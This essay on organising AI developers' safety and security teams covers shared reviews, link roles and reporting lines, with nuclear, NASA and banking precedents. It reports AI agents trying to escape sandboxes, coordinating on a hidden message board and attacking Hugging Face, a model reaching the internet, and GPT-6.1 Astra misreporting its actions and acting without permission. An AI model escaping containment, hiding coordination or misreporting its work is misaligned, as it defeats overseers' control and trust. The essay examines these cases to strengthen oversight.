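6. The record lists the changes that would cancel the approval, and names the people who can suspend it at once.

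### Testing a model with its safeguards off

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well a new model can hack, and its evaluators ask to do 2,000 runs over five days with the misuse classifiers switched off. The request triggers a shared review, in which each team has its own questions to answer.

The misuse team answers these:

- Which classifiers would spoil the measurement, and which can stay on?
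- Who can use the unprotected model, and how do we know that nobody else can?
- Who switches the classifiers back on, and who checks?

The alignment team answers these:

- How often has this model tried to get past its limits?
- Does it behave differently when it recognises a test?
- Which tasks might have no solution?
- What should a monitor treat as a reason to stop a run?

The weight-security team answers these:

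- What can the sandbox connect to, and who last tried to break out of it?
- Which passwords and keys could the model find?
- Does the test put a copy of the weights on less protected machines, such as a contractor's?
- Who can stop every run at once, and how long does that take?

The alignment team reports that the model tried to leave the sandbox twice in 400 rehearsals. The security team thinks any single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. Neither figure is alarming alone. An alignment researcher who trusts the sandbox might approve the test, and so might a security engineer who trusts the model. But 2,000 runs would produce about ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

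The coordinator finds three conflicts. The evaluators want every classifier off, but the security team wants to keep one that blocks outside connections. The decider keeps it, since none of the tasks needs one. The alignment team wants 30 researchers to read the transcripts, which will contain working attacks. The decider lets six read everything and gives the others a description of the model's behaviour. The alignment team also wants someone to watch the runs live, which is possible only in working hours, so the test will take eight days instead of five.

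If the classifier and live monitoring stop nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. The decider accepts that but records two doubts. Two attempts are too few to establish a rate, and if the true rate were three times as high, the risk would be about 3 per cent. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although one agent that finds a way out could leave it open for others.

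The approval ends if the evaluators switch to a later version of the model, give it another tool or add more runs. The teams expected two or three attempts in the first 500 runs, so the approval also ends if the model makes more than five. On-call staff from any of the three teams can suspend the test, but only the decider can restart it.

### The nuclear precedent

American law requires nuclear power plants to make a similar check under 10 CFR 73.58, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on the points where safety and security affect each other. The Commission, which licenses the plants, tightened its security rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001, first through orders and then through its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which also added new requirements.

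Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, an operator must "assess and manage" possible harm to safety and security before changing the plant, its condition or its security. The duty covers maintenance, new procedures, changes to guards' assignments, restrictions on access and "emergent" activities, which would include repairing a pump that fails overnight. An operator that finds a possible conflict must tell the appropriate staff and take steps to compensate for it.

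INSAG-24, a 2010 report by experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that safety and security both aim to protect people and the environment, and that some structures serve both. A reactor's containment building holds in radioactive material after an accident and also shields the reactor from attackers. Other measures help one but hinder the other. For example, barriers that delay intruders also delay staff who need to reach equipment in an emergency.

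A plant operator that wants to lock a door to a manually operated valve would first have to ask how quickly staff could still reach the valve. It might give the control room a key or post a guard who can open the door. Engineers who want to prop the same door open during maintenance would likewise have to consider intruders.

In terms of the six steps, the rule sets the trigger and requires a search for conflicts. It leaves the operator to choose who makes the assessment, whether the two departments meet, and who settles disagreements. The rule's text also doesn't show how many conflicts the checks catch.

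The rule also relies on somebody noticing a change. At a power plant, most changes start with a work order or a new procedure, but a model changes throughout its training even if nobody edits the plan. An AI developer that copied the rule would also need reviews at set points during training, for instance after a certain amount of computation or when a test shows a jump in ability.

### The Safety Advisory Group and safety cases

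OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, could conduct shared reviews. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, that the company had brought all its safety governance under the group. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it, and its leadership was to rotate every year. Axios reported her departure in 2026. OpenAI's published framework didn't name the members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the group included anyone from security. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" inside the company.

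By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before it could reach customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves unclear which cases the group sees.

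OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, also proposes that developers write a safety case for training, as car makers do for a product. It calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

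The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers would remove faulty training tasks, penalise models that exploit them, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. For containment, they would analyse the safety of the exercise and then have copies of the model being trained attack the sandbox. For monitoring, they would watch agents live and store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

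These three parts match the calculation in the hacking example. Alignment training reduces the number of escape attempts, containment reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and monitoring lets people step in before an attempt does harm. A developer can't estimate the risk of a run from only one part, so the people who write a joint safety case have to share their figures.

OpenAI has proposed that several senior leaders review each safety case and that any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the chief scientist and a third person whose Chinese title can mean head of safety or head of security. If it means safety, none of the reviewers named in the report is from security. The leaders responsible for the run would also be judged on the safety case in their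 performance reviews, giving them a personal reason to get it right.

A run is easier to stop when several teams hold vetoes than when one person decides. That is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it leaves nobody responsible for weighing one team's objection against another's. If two teams insisted on incompatible conditions, only the chief executive could settle the dispute.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full.

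### Amodei's proposal for a legal duty

The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would require every frontier developer to carry out a similar assessment before training and before internal use. Anthropic had long supported such a requirement for models on sale. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that outside auditors, either a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation, would check the developer's work and simulate cyberattacks to test how well it protects its weights.

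Mathur's report of the essay lists the subjects of the assessment as alignment, monitoring and security, while Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* lists safety, alignment and security. Covering either set of subjects would take contributions from at least two teams.

Anthropic has begun to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already covered misalignment, monitoring, the security of model weights and review before internal use. But teams can write separate chapters of a report without reading each other's. A law on risk assessment would join the teams only if it required someone to look for conflicts between the chapters.

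### Weaknesses of shared reviews

Reviewers can consider only the information people bring to them. If OpenAI had held a shared review before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, the people who led the response couldn't have mentioned the agents' message board, because they didn't know about it. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring each team to submit all its recent alerts, including those it dismissed, and by letting reviewers open any transcript.

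That doesn't help much against a company that wants to mislead its reviewers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts anyone could write requirements that a determined developer couldn't game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows. A developer's own staff have less reason to game an internal review, unless their bonuses depend on the release date.

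Some models may also never reach a review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, applies its risk process to models that customers use, but to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on research models that OpenAI never meant to release. The September guidelines, by contrast, cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

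Reviewers also cannot consider a failure that nobody has seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during a limited trial among employees, in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Because the trial was small, the company could reconsider its decision before many people depended on the model.

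A review just before release comes after the developer has paid for the training and told customers what to expect. It can still stop a model. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. But by then the company could only discard or retrain it.

Earlier reviews are easier to act on, but they have less evidence to examine because the model can't be tested before it is trained. One way to get evidence sooner is to train a smaller model first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it did smaller-scale training and checked its safeguards. Small runs may not reveal behaviour that appears only in larger models, so the developer still needs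 later reviews.

Reviews also take time. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI. Smaller reviews take time too. If a developer reviewed ten changes a week, and each took three specialists half a day, they would occupy three people full time.

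A developer can save much of that effort by reserving full reviews for dangerous changes, as car makers demand more independent checks for more dangerous components. It could also give standing approval to tests that repeat earlier ones under the same conditions. The teams should write those conditions together, or people will describe new tests as repeats to avoid waiting for a review.

The most serious weakness of shared reviews is that danger can develop between meetings. OpenAI's responders saw agents using the message board on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, so a monthly review might have missed the whole episode.

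Reviews therefore need to be triggered by events as well as dates. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. When a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November, OpenAI had built a system that can stop research work within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in an emergency now comes from people deciding whether to give that order, and the joint alert rule gives them at most 30 minutes to decide.

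Slower changes also need a trigger for review. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if a new connection to other software raises the risk. Six months is a long time in AI development, so the requirement to revise after these changes probably matters more than the regular check.

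Whoever receives a warning also needs standing authority to act on it. If the security engineer on call at night can suspend an approval, the developer loses a few hours of computing when the alarm is false. Requiring the engineer to find a vice-president first may leave an agent free to act during those hours. Restarting should be harder than stopping, as OpenAI's restart of 7 July showed.

Many disagreements are too small for a shared review. Nobody will assemble three teams and an executive to decide whether one researcher may read one set of transcripts, but a few weeks of refused requests could leave the alignment team without the evidence it needs for the next review.

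## What can one person appointed to link the teams achieve?

When the security team refuses to let an alignment researcher read a set of test transcripts, a person appointed to link the teams could settle the matter the same afternoon, without anyone calling a review or writing to an executive. The company might let that person grant up to five named researchers access for 30 days, once somebody has removed the passwords from the files. But the company would then depend on one person's judgement, memory and working hours.

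### Forms of the role

The job comes in at least five forms, which need different amounts of access, time and power.

| Form | What the person does | Access and time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison | Passes information to the other team while keeping an ordinary job in one of them | Both teams' plans and incident summaries; a few hours a week | To ask either team a question and get an answer |
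| Placed engineer | Works in the other team for some months, for example a security engineer who helps alignment researchers build training tasks | The host team's files as well as the home team's; full time | To raise a concern with the home team without the host manager's permission |
| Coordinator | Calls meetings, keeps the list of unresolved conflicts and chases people for answers | Both teams' plans and meetings; at least half the week | To call a meeting and set a deadline |
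| Joint incident lead | Directs staff from both teams during an emergency | Current and past alerts from both teams; on-call shifts | To stop a run, and to give both teams orders until the incident ends |
| Senior officer | Decides disputes that the teams can't settle | All records of both teams; full time, probably with staff | To decide, to stop work, and to take a dispute to the chief executive |

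Only the incident lead and the senior officer can settle a conflict, so only they hold a full interface role. The others are like the safety managers on some car projects, who can only recommend a release.

A link person who reads only one team's records will mostly pass on that team's view. At OpenAI, a joint incident lead who had the alerts from both 27 June and 5 July 2026 could have connected the failed server with the agents' message board. But anyone who steals the link person's password can read both teams' files, so the developer should log what the link person opens and keep the most sensitive files on machines that don't allow copying.

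The person also needs to attend each team's meetings, because people discuss plans before they write them down. If each team meets for three hours a week, this takes nine hours for three teams and 18 for six, nearly half a working week.

The right to stop work matters most when time is short. Suppose the link person learns at six in the evening that evaluators are about to run a hacking test in a sandbox that security staff haven't checked. The right lets the link person delay the test until morning without having to persuade the manager who wants the results. The manager may try to overrule the delay, so the link person also needs permission in advance to appeal to someone more senior.

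### How many contacts one person saves

If every team deals directly with every other, n teams need n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 3 for three teams and 15 for six. A link person needs only one contact in each team, or three contacts for three teams and six for six.

A developer with only an alignment team, a misuse team and a weight-security team doesn't reduce the number of contacts by appointing one person to link them, because three teams need three contacts either way. It needs another reason for the appointment, such as settling disputes or noticing that two warnings are related. Appointing someone does reduce the number of contacts once there are more teams to link, such as those that run the computing clusters, build training tasks and deal with outside testers.

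The link person still has to handle everything that passes between each pair of teams, so the work grows faster than the number of teams. Suppose each pair has four matters a week to discuss and each matter takes the link person 40 minutes. Three teams form three pairs and produce 12 matters, or 8 hours of work. Six teams form 15 pairs and produce 60 matters, or 40 hours, which leaves no time for meetings, reading or emergencies.

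Messages also change hands more often when they go through a link person. If one warning in ten gets lost at each handover, 90 per cent arrive by direct contact but only 81 per cent through a link person. A good link person might do better, because he or she knows whom to tell and how to explain the warning.

### Galbraith's ranking

The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith explained in his 1974 article *Organization Design* why companies need links between teams. He started from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people can take in only so much information. Rules can coordinate predictable work, with managers dealing with the exceptions. Uncertain work produces more exceptions, until the managers can't keep up. One remedy is to let people in different departments settle matters among themselves.

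Galbraith ranked the ways of doing this by how much information they can carry:

1. direct contact between two managers who share a problem
2. a liaison between two departments
3. a task force, which brings several departments together for one problem and then disbands
4. a permanent team drawn from several departments
5. an integrator, whose whole job is to coordinate specialists whom he or she doesn't manage
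6. a linking manager, who is an integrator with formal power, for example over part of the departments' budgets
7. a matrix, in which specialists report to two managers, one for their profession and one for the product

Galbraith ranked seven forms of coordination between departments. The higher forms cost more, so a company should use the lowest one that is adequate for its work. Galbraith put the integrator above the permanent team because a group of equals from different departments may need somebody to bring it to a decision. By that reasoning, a developer that already holds shared reviews may still need a link person to prepare them and follow them up. However, Galbraith based the ranking on an argument about information, not on a measured comparison of the seven forms.

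Daft and Lengel (1986) built on Galbraith's work and argued that managers' main difficulty is often a lack of clarity, not a lack of data. In 1999, for example, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another team read them as metric. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem on 27 June, when they saw the message board but let the test go on. A liaison who only forwarded messages would have helped little in either case, but one who understood both kinds of work might have asked what the figures or messages meant.

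The right link also depends on how the teams' work fits together. *Toward a Theory of Organizational Integration* (2018) distinguishes pooled, sequential and reciprocal dependence between units. Two teams that share only a computing budget have pooled dependence, and a rule for dividing the budget may be enough. Evaluators who wait for security staff to approve a sandbox depend on them sequentially, which a coordinator with a schedule can manage. After a model escapes, the dependence is reciprocal, because the security repair depends on what the model tends to do and the next test depends on the repair. The teams then need somebody who can keep both sides talking and make decisions.

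### What Lawrence and Lorsch found

In 1967, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School published the classic study of linking departments, which compared the sales, production, and research and development departments of six organisations. Sales dealt with the market, production with its technology and economics, and research and development with science, so the departments had reason to think and work differently. Lawrence and Lorsch called such differences "differentiation" and the quality of cooperation between departments "integration". According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast in which academics discuss well-known management texts, the most economically successful organisations achieved both.

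The successful firms kept their specialists distinct and put effort into linking them, which is evidence against the view that departments cooperate best when they resemble each other. For an AI developer, this suggests keeping alignment researchers and security engineers in their own professions and investing in the people who link them.

Lawrence and Lorsch also described what made linking staff effective. These staff had an outlook between those of the departments they linked, so someone linking research and sales cared about both next year's science and this month's orders. Their influence came more from knowledge than rank, and the company rewarded them for the departments' joint results. They brought conflicts into the open and worked through them, whereas less effective organisations smoothed conflicts over or let the stronger side force a decision.

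A security engineer appointed as a link would need to know enough about model training that alignment researchers take them seriously. If the chief information security officer sets the engineer's bonus, the alignment team will expect the engineer to side with security.

Six organisations are a small sample, and a firm that was already making money could more easily afford linking staff. The advice on conflict has a further problem. In *A Constructive Replication of the Lawrence and Lorsch Conflict Resolution Methodology*, Fry, Kidron and colleagues (1980) gave the questions about conflict to another sample of managers. Factor analysis, a statistical method that shows whether answers to different questions cluster together, didn't produce clear clusters for the three styles of handling conflict. Open discussion may still be the best way to handle a dispute, but the questionnaire is weak evidence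 for it. The failed replication doesn't affect the finding that successful firms combined specialisation with cooperation.

### What later studies add

More recently, researchers have studied multiteam systems, in which teams depend on each other to reach shared goals. DeChurch et al. (2006) found that leadership affected such a system's performance indirectly. That fits the position of a link person, who can improve the result only by changing what the teams do.

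In *Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems*, Davison, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2012) observed 233 systems, each with three specialised teams of six people, in an exercise that combined features of a laboratory experiment and fieldwork. Performance could suffer when ordinary members coordinated directly across team boundaries. Coordination by the systems' leaders and by people appointed to link the teams helped, but only when it centred on the team that mattered most for the task.

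At an AI developer, the most important team changes with the task. Before a hacking test it may be the security staff responsible for the sandbox, and after a model has started deceiving its testers it is the alignment team. If these results carry over, a link person would be more useful focusing on the team that matters most at the time than giving every team equal attention.

*Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems* (De Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2016), which shares authors with the 2012 study, reports a simulation with 3,304 people on a leadership course, in 236 systems of 14. It tested whether it helps to have generalists, people with experience of several functions. Generalists understand their colleagues' constraints, but they may avoid the hardest specialist work because they lack depth. The results supported the idea that a central team in close contact with the specialised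 teams could provide the benefits of generalists without this drawback. De Vries and colleagues add that such a team can guide specialists but usually lacks the time, staff and expertise to do their work. A single person would have less of all three.

The evidence on placing engineers in other departments is mixed. *Product-Process Development Integration in Manufacturing* reports a postal survey of 43 firms in which those that moved engineers between product design and manufacturing had higher sales per employee. A survey like this can't show whether moving engineers raised sales or whether richer firms moved more engineers. De Vries and colleagues cite one earlier study in which staff with experience of several functions strengthened cooperation between departments, and another in which moving staff between departments didn't help.

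New links also take time to work. *Managing Boundaries in Multiteam Structures* follows teams from several organisations that began working together in a joint structure called the ROCC. Their performance improved significantly, but only gradually, as they learned where to cooperate and where to defend their own interests. A developer that appoints a link person after an incident shouldn't expect much in the first few weeks, which may be when it restarts its tests.

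### An experiment with AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared having one designated safety lead with other ways of assigning responsibility. The teams consisted entirely of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models, so the results show how such agents behave and can only suggest ideas about people.

In the main task, a manager agent and eight coder agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The two goals conflicted by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else was discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

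A single agent working alone usually gave more weight to safety than a team did. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap:

- They had the manager agent name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file.
- They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- They required coders to pass safety concerns to the manager agent, which decided what to do.
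- They had the manager agent write a document setting out the safety requirements before it divided up the work.

Averaged over five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with an ordinary team, and 24 points higher with a single agent. The document alone added 15 points, and the lead and document together added 32. Neither making everyone responsible nor passing concerns to the manager reliably closed the gap between the team and the single agent. The lead's effect varied widely by model, adding 79 points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and nothing with the older Opus 4.1.

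Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone. Coders in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it missed sick patients, and fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted statistically for about three-quarters of the gain from the safety lead. That share is less certain than the gain itself, because the researchers assigned the leads at random but only observed the behaviours.

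The result was much weaker on the second task, in which teams built software to recommend news articles and the safety score measured how much misinformation the software avoided. A safety lead alone added 1.5 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The lead and the document together added 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. A lead can't correct a problem that nobody notices, and agents discovered harm in about 7 per cent of ordinary team runs on this task, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task.

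Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. They added an ethics lead who had authority over the team but was outside the normal chain of delegation. When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, these teams' proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's, though another Claude model did the scoring.

Unlike a human link person, the safety lead could edit anybody's work, and its colleagues ran on the same model and shared its goals. It also had no career to protect and no rival department to placate. It is still worth testing in human teams whether naming one person does more than reminding everyone, provided that person can see the whole system and is allowed to change it.

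### How the role fails

Making someone responsible for coordination without giving them authority may leave a company worse off than before, because each team assumes the coordinator is handling the problem, while the coordinator can only ask the teams to handle it. A developer can check for this by reviewing its last bad decision and asking what a coordinator could have done. On 27 June at OpenAI, a coordinator could have told alignment staff about the message board, but could not have stopped the test without the authority to do so.

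An overloaded link person is easy to spot because requests wait longer each week. They can reduce their workload by turning repeated decisions into rules. If researchers ask for the same kind of transcript three times and the answer is always yes, the security team can approve the next request without consulting the link person. Hiring an assistant also helps, but the two then have to keep each other informed.

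One person who works 40 hours a week is off duty for 128 of the 168 hours. The alerts at OpenAI on 27 June and 19 July, and the investigation of the failed server on 5 July, all fell at weekends. Covering every hour would take at least five people, so several people have to share the role of joint incident lead on a rota. A coordinator can work office hours, provided that urgent alerts go straight to both teams' on-call staff.

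The link person may also leave, and their knowledge of whom to ask and what the teams have informally agreed is hard to write down. A deputy from the other profession would help preserve that knowledge and could also correct the link person's bias. The two should keep a record of decisions and the reasons for them that both teams can read.

Finally, the teams may stop talking to each other because the link person does it for them. An alignment researcher who used to walk over to the security team might start sending the link person a note instead, and after a year know nobody there. Some of this lost contact is welcome if Davison and colleagues are right that contact between ordinary members can hurt performance. Priorities and disputes can go through the link person, but urgent warnings and technical questions should go directly between the teams, because warnings can't wait and questions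 lose detail when a third person repeats them. The link person can prevent much of the damage by bringing specialists from both teams into one conversation instead of carrying messages between them. The company can test for the problem when the link person takes a two-week holiday. If warnings stop passing between the teams during that time, the teams still depend on the link person to communicate.

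## Whom should the safety and security functions answer to?

Someone who links the alignment and security teams may work well with both and still report to an executive whose bonus depends on releasing the model. A developer therefore has to decide both how closely to join its safety and security functions and how independent they should be from the people who build and sell its models.

### Joined teams can be independent or not

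Car makers judge a reviewer's independence by management, resources and release authority. An AI developer can judge a safety or security team's independence the same way, by asking who sets its budget, who can dismiss its staff and who can overrule its objections. If all three powers belong to executives who also have to meet training schedules or sales targets, the team isn't independent, even if it works well with other teams.

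| | Tied to the builders | Independent of the builders |
|---|---|---|
| Merged team | Its manager reports to the head of research | Its manager reports to a chief risk officer with no part in training or sales |
| Shared review | The head of research hears all the teams and decides | An executive without release targets decides |
| Interface role | The head of product sets the link person's pay | The link person reports to the chief executive and can appeal to a board committee |

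A developer can also separate the two functions from each other without separating either from the builders. OpenAI may be an example. Its safety teams are under research, and its security teams are under Greg Brockman, according to the March press reports. In July Brockman also took over the ChatGPT product business, according to a CNBC report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If he still runs security, the two functions answer to different executives, one responsible for building the models and the other for selling them.

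No team inside a company is fully independent, because the chief executive wants both safety and revenue. How independent a team is mostly determines whether a dispute reaches the chief executive or the board before someone with a stake in the release settles it.

### The case for putting safety under research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave speed as a reason for the July change. In the memo that PYMNTS quotes, he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He added in his public statement that safety staff should shape decisions earlier.

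A warning about a faulty training task is most useful while developers can still change the run, as when Anthropic had to discard only three days of training. Researchers who share a manager with safety staff may also give those staff computing time and unfinished results without negotiation.

OpenAI's defenders made a similar argument in 2024, after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned and the company moved the remaining members into its wider research department. Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought the separate team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Holmes added that critics had good reason for doubt, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman and three other directors, who together made up half of the board,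 also sat on the new Safety and Security Committee. Altman left the committee later that year.

The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team also weakens the case for separate teams, because being separate on the organisation chart didn't protect it. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the company's computing power. When its co-leader Jan Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TNW.

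The choice of manager matters too. Mia Glaese was OpenAI's head of alignment before her promotion, so the July change put a safety specialist in a senior research post. In October Aleksander Madry, who once led the Preparedness team, returned to OpenAI to work alongside the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), Pachocki had asked Madry for help with the pace and implications of AI progress and how these should influence the company's strategy. An adviser in that position may be able to affect which models the company trains.

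### The case against

When the safety function is part of research, the person who gains from a release also judges its risk. Test results are often ambiguous, and even an honest manager who has spent six months on a model will be inclined to read an odd transcript as a fluke. Staff may also soften their warnings because that manager decides their promotions.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* accepts that safety staff who sit with researchers can find problems sooner, but asks who can push back when the safest choice conflicts with a release. More critically, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, argues that although Chen's memo named faster releases as a source of strain, OpenAI reorganised its staff instead of slowing down, and placed safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases.

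OpenAI's later conduct counts partly against that criticism. After the reorganisation, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Safety staff inside research could evidently win some disputes, at least after a public scandal, though outsiders can't see the ones they lost.

The power to dismiss reviewers is a stronger reason for concern. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. OpenAI denies that their warnings were the reason. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but a dismissal can have this effect whatever the reason for it. Companies commonly ask the board to approve the removal of their chief auditor, and a developer could give the same protection to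 the people who judge its models.

A safety team has to notice a problem and then get somebody to act on it, and the two sides are arguing about different steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team inside research notices 80 per cent of serious problems in time but gets action on only 60 per cent of those, so it prevents 48 per cent. A team outside research might notice only 50 per cent but get action on 90 per cent of those, so it would prevent 45 per cent. Small changes to these figures could reverse the order.

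If safety staff worked beside the researchers but someone outside research set their pay and settled their objections, the developer might get the better figure at each step, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. That is probably optimistic, because researchers may be warier of colleagues who answer to someone else. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer can make separate decisions about where reviewers sit and whom they report to.

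### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August and blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam. The managers of the shuttle programme were responsible for its cost, schedule and safety, and they could waive their own technical requirements. The manager who chaired the main meetings during the flight was also due to help manage the next launch, which would have to be delayed if the foam turned out to be a serious danger. The safety staff depended on the programme for their funding.

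The board recommended that NASA create an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme. It alone would grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

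NASA carried this out in stages. In 2003 it set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and analyses. It then made its chief engineer the technical authority, who could delegate decisions to senior engineers. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, replaced that system with one based at the agency's field centres. Programme managers form one chain of command, and engineering and safety officials form another, which is funded from outside the programmes. If officials in the two chains disagree, the dispute can rise through both until it reaches the administrator.

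In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight since the accident, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle landed safely, which doesn't prove he was right. But unlike in 2003, the objection reached the top of the agency, and a named person made the decision knowing about it.

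The precedent supports moving waivers and readiness checks away from the people with a deadline. It applies only partly to an AI developer, which has few settled technical standards to waive. A model also keeps changing during training, so an authority outside research would need constant access to the run to know what it was approving.

### Whom the security chief reports to

Security specialists have long debated whether the chief information security officer should report to the chief information officer, who wants new systems delivered on time. Some evidence supports a separate reporting line. *CSO* magazine, which ran a survey with the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2014 that companies whose security chief reported to the chief information officer had 14 per cent more downtime from security incidents and 46 per cent higher financial losses than companies whose security chief reported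 to the chief executive.

Companies reported these figures themselves, and those that give their security chief a senior post probably differ in other ways, such as spending more on security. Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) similarly found that information security breaches were less likely at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. That finding concerns the seniority of IT and leaves open whether security should be independent of it. The evidence is too thin to settle whom the people who guard model weights should answer to, though it is easy to imagine a conflict if they report to the executive in charge of computing clusters. That executive wants researchers to start work quickly, and each access check slows them down.

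### The three-lines model

Banks and other large companies often use the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, promotes. It divides people by their relation to a risk:

- Risk owners do the work that creates the risk, and they manage it day to day.
- Risk overseers set limits, monitor the owners and challenge them.
- Internal auditors check both the owners and the overseers, and report to the board.

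In a reinforcement learning run, the owners would be the researchers who train the model and the engineers who operate the sandbox. The overseers would set the conditions for the run and could refuse to allow it. The auditors would later check whether the overseers applied those conditions and whether anyone quietly waived them.

An alignment team can include both risk owners and overseers. Staff who build training data and tasks are risk owners because they help make the model, while those who write the alignment assessment before release are overseers. A security team can also include both, since some engineers run the access controls and others simulate break-ins. The argument for putting safety under research is strong for the people who shape training but much weaker for those who assess the model.

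A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security, because responsibilities had blurred and the overseers lacked the status to challenge staff who brought in money. A junior safety officer at an AI developer would lack that status too, even with a perfect reporting line.

### Internal audit at AI developers

For the auditors' part of this model, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) divides audits into three levels. An audit of the AI model checks, for example, whether classifiers block harmful answers. An audit of the surrounding systems covers weight protection, access, monitoring and incident response. An audit of governance covers release decisions, escalation and the board's oversight.

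Each level misses something. Tests of a model don't reveal whether a thief could copy it, and they go out of date quickly. Governance audits are the cheapest, but they can approve procedures that nobody follows. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax. In 2017 it had written policies for handling security incidents, but attackers exploited a known flaw that it had left unrepaired.

Auditors who cover all three levels can follow one risk across alignment, misuse and security staff without changing whom those staff report to. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's auditors could have started from the sighting of the agents' message board in late May and found where the warning stopped being passed on. OpenAI's board would then have had a single account covering both safety and security.

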